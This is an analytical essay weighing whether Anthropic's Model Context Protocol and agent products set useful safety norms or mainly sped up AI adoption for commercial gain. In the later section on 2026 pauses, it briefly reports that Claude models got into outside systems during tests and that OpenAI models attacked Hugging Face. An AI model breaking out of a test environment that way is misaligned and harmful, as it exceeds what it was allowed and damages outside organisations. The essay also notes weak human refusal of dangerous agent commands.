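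Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use its models. An agent that works for an hour usually processes far more text than a chatbot that answers one question, so Anthropic earns more when agents do longer jobs with more tools. Free connectors help agents do those jobs, whoever writes the protocol.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, or 86% of the October run rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so one slow quarter wouldn't force it to launch anything, though several slow years might.

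### Why a commercial motive doesn't refute the argument

Anthropic's reasons for releasing MCP have no bearing on whether early protocols last or whether consent prompts prevent harm. Both are factual questions, like whether a lock is safe. A locksmith who tells a homeowner that her lock is unsafe may be right even though he hopes to sell her a new one, and she can find out by testing it.

Anthropic's motive matters when outsiders can't check its claim and have to take its word. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that MCP's norms do more good than its acceleration does harm. Suppose also that Anthropic would claim this with 95% probability if it were true and, because it has so much to gain, with 80% probability if it were false. On hearing the claim, the outsider should raise her estimate to only about 54%. These numbers are invented, but a claim is weak evidence whenever the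 speaker would probably have made it even if it were false.

Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic made one when it admitted to NIST that the market for agent tools rewards shipping fast. Its finding that paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is a less clear case. The finding reflects badly on a safeguard the company had shipped, but it also supported the switch to Auto mode, which lets customers run agents for longer. Someone outside Anthropic should repeat the experiment before others rely on it.

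Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, made the complaint about incentives early, in an April 2023 note titled *Anthropic*. He was responding to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, where he found no discussion of what the founders, funders, employees or the organization itself stood to gain. He thought they would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and wrote that if Anthropic meant to resist those incentives, it had to explain at length how. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

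His note also quotes a critic, Oliver of Lightcone, who thought Anthropic's plan was for good people to gain positions of influence and then behave better than the others who hold them. Oliver wrote that such a plan isn't doomed but depends on trusting the company's leaders, and that without that trust, Anthropic has only added another competitor to an arms race.

Other critics in the AI safety movement say that Anthropic's leaders have already lost some of this trust. They say at least two early investors left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its rivals' models. Some employees have reportedly replied that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. Even if that is true, people with a lot of money at stake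 mistook a plan for a promise. Anthropic's statements about agents could easily be misread in the same way, because hoping to help establish standards commits the company to very little.

These critics also doubt that Anthropic's board would stop its executives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, so ordinary investors can't outvote them. This gives Anthropic unusual freedom to turn down profitable work. It also makes the trust the main check on the founders, and critics complain that the trust chose directors for their experience in growing companies rather than in AI safety.

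Sharma (2026) says in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. No governance document can establish in advance whether it would.

### Would the argument justify any launch?

In outline, the norm-setting argument is that the technology is coming anyway, that a careful company will build it more carefully, and that others may copy the careful parts. This argument applies to nearly any AI product. A lab could use it to defend a system that writes political ads tailored to each voter, provided each ad carried a small label identifying it as machine-written. If the argument supports every launch, it can't help a lab decide which launches to make.

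Some critics think safety arguments have already been used to rationalize acceleration, and call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. Several of the founders helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The critics say the founders reasoned at the time that somebody would soon build much larger models, so careful people should build them first and make them safe. The critics doubt that anybody else was about to do so, since Google, which had invented the underlying technology, was holding back. They add that a company racing to the bottom could offer the same justification.

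An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called this account one-sided, arguing that commercial success can be part of a good safety strategy, for instance because revenue pays for safety research on large models. The employee wrote down in advance what would be reasons to quit, and says none of them has happened. That is some evidence of sincerity, but the employee's judgment rests partly on information that isn't public. Other defenders of working at the frontier argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the labs will fill up with people who don't worry.

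The critics are right about the vague version of the argument. To make it testable, a lab could state before a launch which convention it expects rivals to adopt, by when, and what result would convince it that the plan had failed. Some launches would fail this test. The political advertising system probably would, because rivals gain nothing from copying the label.

Anthropic launched MCP with a set of consent principles, so it was already considering safety, but it added its security rationale for shared infrastructure only later. We would expect this order if the rationale were a rationalization, but also if Anthropic wrote its launch announcement for programmers and worked out the wider case afterwards.

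Defenders often say that rivals would have shipped agents anyway. This is plausible, since developers were already connecting models to tools with custom code, and one early investor in Anthropic has argued that the company would have raised the money without him. If OpenAI and Microsoft would have built agents without MCP, Anthropic deserves little blame for the acceleration. But it also deserves little credit for permission prompts, which weakens the case for norm-setting. Both companies would probably have asked users for permission without MCP, as they do for tools that don't use the protocol.

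The argument for building depends on the more specific claim that rivals were certain to ship agents but might have left out the safeguards. That claim is believable for the read-only label, but not for the habit of asking before a deletion.

### What would a sincere norm-setter do?

Outsiders can learn about a company's motives from an action only if a purely commercial firm would have been less likely to take it. The company has to give up something that it can't expect to get back through sales, reputation or avoided lawsuits, and outsiders need some way to see what it gave up.

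Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 comes close to showing that the company will act against its commercial interest. It gave up months in a market that ChatGPT then opened, and it had no customers to impress by waiting. Its record on agents is more ambiguous.

MCP launched with advisory principles that left consent to the host. Anthropic may have done this because a protocol can't enforce consent, or because it wanted to avoid anything that might put developers off. Publishing advisory principles required almost no sacrifice, so it is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic could have made a bigger sacrifice by delaying the release until its software kits had cautious defaults. That it didn't counts slightly against the norm-setting account, though a small team in a hurry could have missed the option.

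The donation to the Linux Foundation looks like a sacrifice because Anthropic gave away something valuable. But a company that sells models gains when the things that make models useful are free, and it also gains when its rivals' customers build connectors that work with Claude. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of only $386 million. Katz and Shapiro's finding that small firms favor compatibility would predict an open protocol from a company of that size, whatever it believed about safety. In March 2026 Anthropic also told NIST that neutral foundations help keep agent standards "under American stewardship", an attractive argument to put to a US agency. (It said there that it had donated MCP less than a year after releasing it. The gap was about a year and two weeks, a trivial slip, but one that makes the company look quicker to give up control.)

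Whether Anthropic gave up much control is also debatable. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, supports the donation but warns that the Agentic AI Foundation's large members could capture MCP without needing to control the specification. The concern is more about these members' products than about the $350,000 that each founding platinum member contributed, which is a trivial sum for companies such as Google and Microsoft.

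The comparison is with Android, Google's phone operating system. Its core is open source, but manufacturers who wanted Google's app store or maps had to install the whole set of Google apps and make some of them defaults. Many other apps relied on Google's services, so a phone without those services was hard to sell. In 2018 the EU ruled much of this illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion.

Asimov's Addendum describes early signs of something similar with agents. A few days before the donation, Anthropic released features that make MCP more efficient, but added them to its own software kit rather than to the protocol. OpenAI and Google now offer to run a developer's whole agent on their servers. The provider's own tools can respond quickly there, while calls to outside MCP servers have to travel over the internet. Developers may come to favour the provider's tools and find it hard to leave.

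There is also evidence on the other side. After OpenAI introduced its own way of showing apps inside ChatGPT, it worked with Anthropic and an independent project on a shared extension to MCP. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, has argued that dominance in open-source projects comes from merit, not vendor control. Providers could also let developers run their MCP servers next to the hosted agent, which would remove most of the delay.

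Capture could strengthen or weaken consent, because a dominant host could impose a strict prompt on everyone, as Chrome did with its warnings, or drop the prompt for everyone. The foundation would have little say either way.

Anthropic's submission to NIST is easier to read as self-interest. Opposing technical mandates helps Anthropic sell agents, and so does warning that requiring human approval for every action would remove much of their benefit. But Anthropic may also oppose mandates because nobody yet knows which designs are safest. MCP's first authorization framework needed revision so quickly that it would have made a poor law.

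A company that wanted to bind itself could have opposed broad mandates and still asked for a few narrow ones. MCP's rule about showing users a command before running it was an obvious candidate. Anthropic did suggest that governments might, where appropriate, write expectations about measurement into regulation, and it asked NIST to define secure-by-default tools. NIST also doesn't regulate, so it would have been an odd place to ask for a law. Critics focus more on state legislation, and accuse Anthropic of working to weaken safety bills in California and New York while claiming to support regulation.

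Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the kind of promise this test looks for, a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, perhaps because the old thresholds were unworkable. But a purely commercial firm would also have dropped the pledge when it might soon have to pause, so the change gives outsiders no reason to think Anthropic is different.

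That leaves the pauses of 2026, which did slow Anthropic down. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. After Claude models got into outside systems during tests, the company also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

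The delay over theft fits either motive, because model weights could be dangerous if stolen and are also the company's most valuable property. The other pauses followed break-ins at real organizations, shortly before a stock market listing, when any firm's lawyers would have advised caution. OpenAI also paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face. If a competitor does the same thing in the same circumstances, the pause is better evidence of the circumstances than of either company's values.

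Outsiders also can't see how much revenue the pauses cost Anthropic. Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, but any sales lost by delaying a model would show up later. The pauses are the best evidence of restraint in the agent period, but even they don't clearly pass the test.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, mentioned in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), may have cost Anthropic more. But that dispute was about what one customer could do with Claude, so it offers little evidence about why Anthropic builds tools for everyone else's agents.

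### Calling for a slowdown while raising money

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Moran quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that labs host outside evaluators, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general call and promised to match that commitment. Neither promise covered the pace of progress. Elon Musk, whose lab competes with both, wrote that Amodei was right.

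Anthropic filed publicly for its stock market listing six weeks after the essay. The sale on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That day Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that the money strengthened the company's resolve.

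He could be right about that, since a company with large reserves can survive a delay that would ruin a poorer one. A company can also consistently want a slowdown that applies to everyone and keep pace with its competitors until there is one. A cynic would answer that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead, and that the essay asked Anthropic to give up very little on its own. The listing has also given more people a reason to want fast growth. The Tech Portal noted that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, which is the sort of incentive that Matuschak wanted Anthropic to discuss in 2023.

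Still, the promise is useful because it is definite. If Anthropic releases a model while its own staff or evaluators say they need more time, people can cite the promise as evidence against the company.

### Does the acceleration cost more than the norms gain?

The remaining charge doesn't depend on anyone's character. Assessing it means starting with the harm agents would have done without MCP, adding the harm from any extra or earlier use that MCP caused, and subtracting the harm prevented by safeguards that products wouldn't otherwise have had. Less directly, agent sales may speed up the development of more dangerous models, and they may also pay for research that makes those models safer. The calculation should include these effects and the ordinary benefits of agents, such as hours of tedious work saved.

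| Quantity | Closest evidence | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use that MCP caused | Downloads of its software kits | How much agents would have spread without it |
| Safeguards that MCP caused | Rivals' use of its read-only label | How often rivals would have asked permission anyway |
| Harm that the safeguards prevent | Testers' refusal of 13.6% of dangerous commands | Harm prevented in ordinary work |
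| Faster development of frontier models | Anthropic's revenue and its use of Claude | How much sooner dangerous capabilities will arrive |
| Safety research that agent sales paid for | Anthropic's published research | How much of it needed that money, and what it prevented |

Even the downloads are hard to interpret, because cheaper and better models would have increased the use of agents with or without a common protocol. Rijo reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with the previous model.

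The link to frontier development is more worrying, because agents now help to build their successors. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Claude also helps to run experiments, prepare training data and conduct safety audits. Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", concedes that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating figures, and has a commercial interest in the statistic because it sells Claude. But if the claim is even roughly right, better coding agents speed up the development of the next model as well as customers' work. How much MCP adds to this is unknown. It may be little, since a lab can connect an agent to its own systems without a public standard.

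By a rough calculation, even a small acceleration in adoption could cancel the benefit of consent prompts. Suppose that agent use triples every year, that harm rises in proportion to use, and that the prompts prevent 13.6% of the harm. Suppose also, very generously to MCP, that no product would have had prompts without it. If MCP brought adoption forward by about seven weeks, the extra use would add as much harm at any given time as the prompts prevent. With slower growth, adoption would have to come forward by more than seven weeks to cancel the benefit.

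The calculation also points to the best argument for norm-setting. Adoption can't triple forever, and the head start disappears once nearly everyone who wants an agent has one. A good convention keeps preventing harm for as long as people follow it, so its benefits could eventually outweigh the harm from a temporary acceleration. That depends on the convention lasting, and Anthropic has already moved its own products away from asking permission before each action.

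It also works only for harms that scale with use, such as deleted emails and stolen files. For the risks that Amodei describes in his essay, time matters because researchers need it to learn how to control more capable systems. A permission prompt can't later make up for reaching a dangerous capability seven weeks early. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, a product that used up even a few months would need a large benefit to justify it.

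Anthropic could reduce some of this uncertainty. Because it bills customers by use, it could measure how much agent work customers bought before and after connecting their first MCP server, then compare the change with that of similar customers who never connected one. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that connect tools are probably planning to use agents more anyway. But it would provide a first estimate of the acceleration, and Anthropic could let outside researchers check it.
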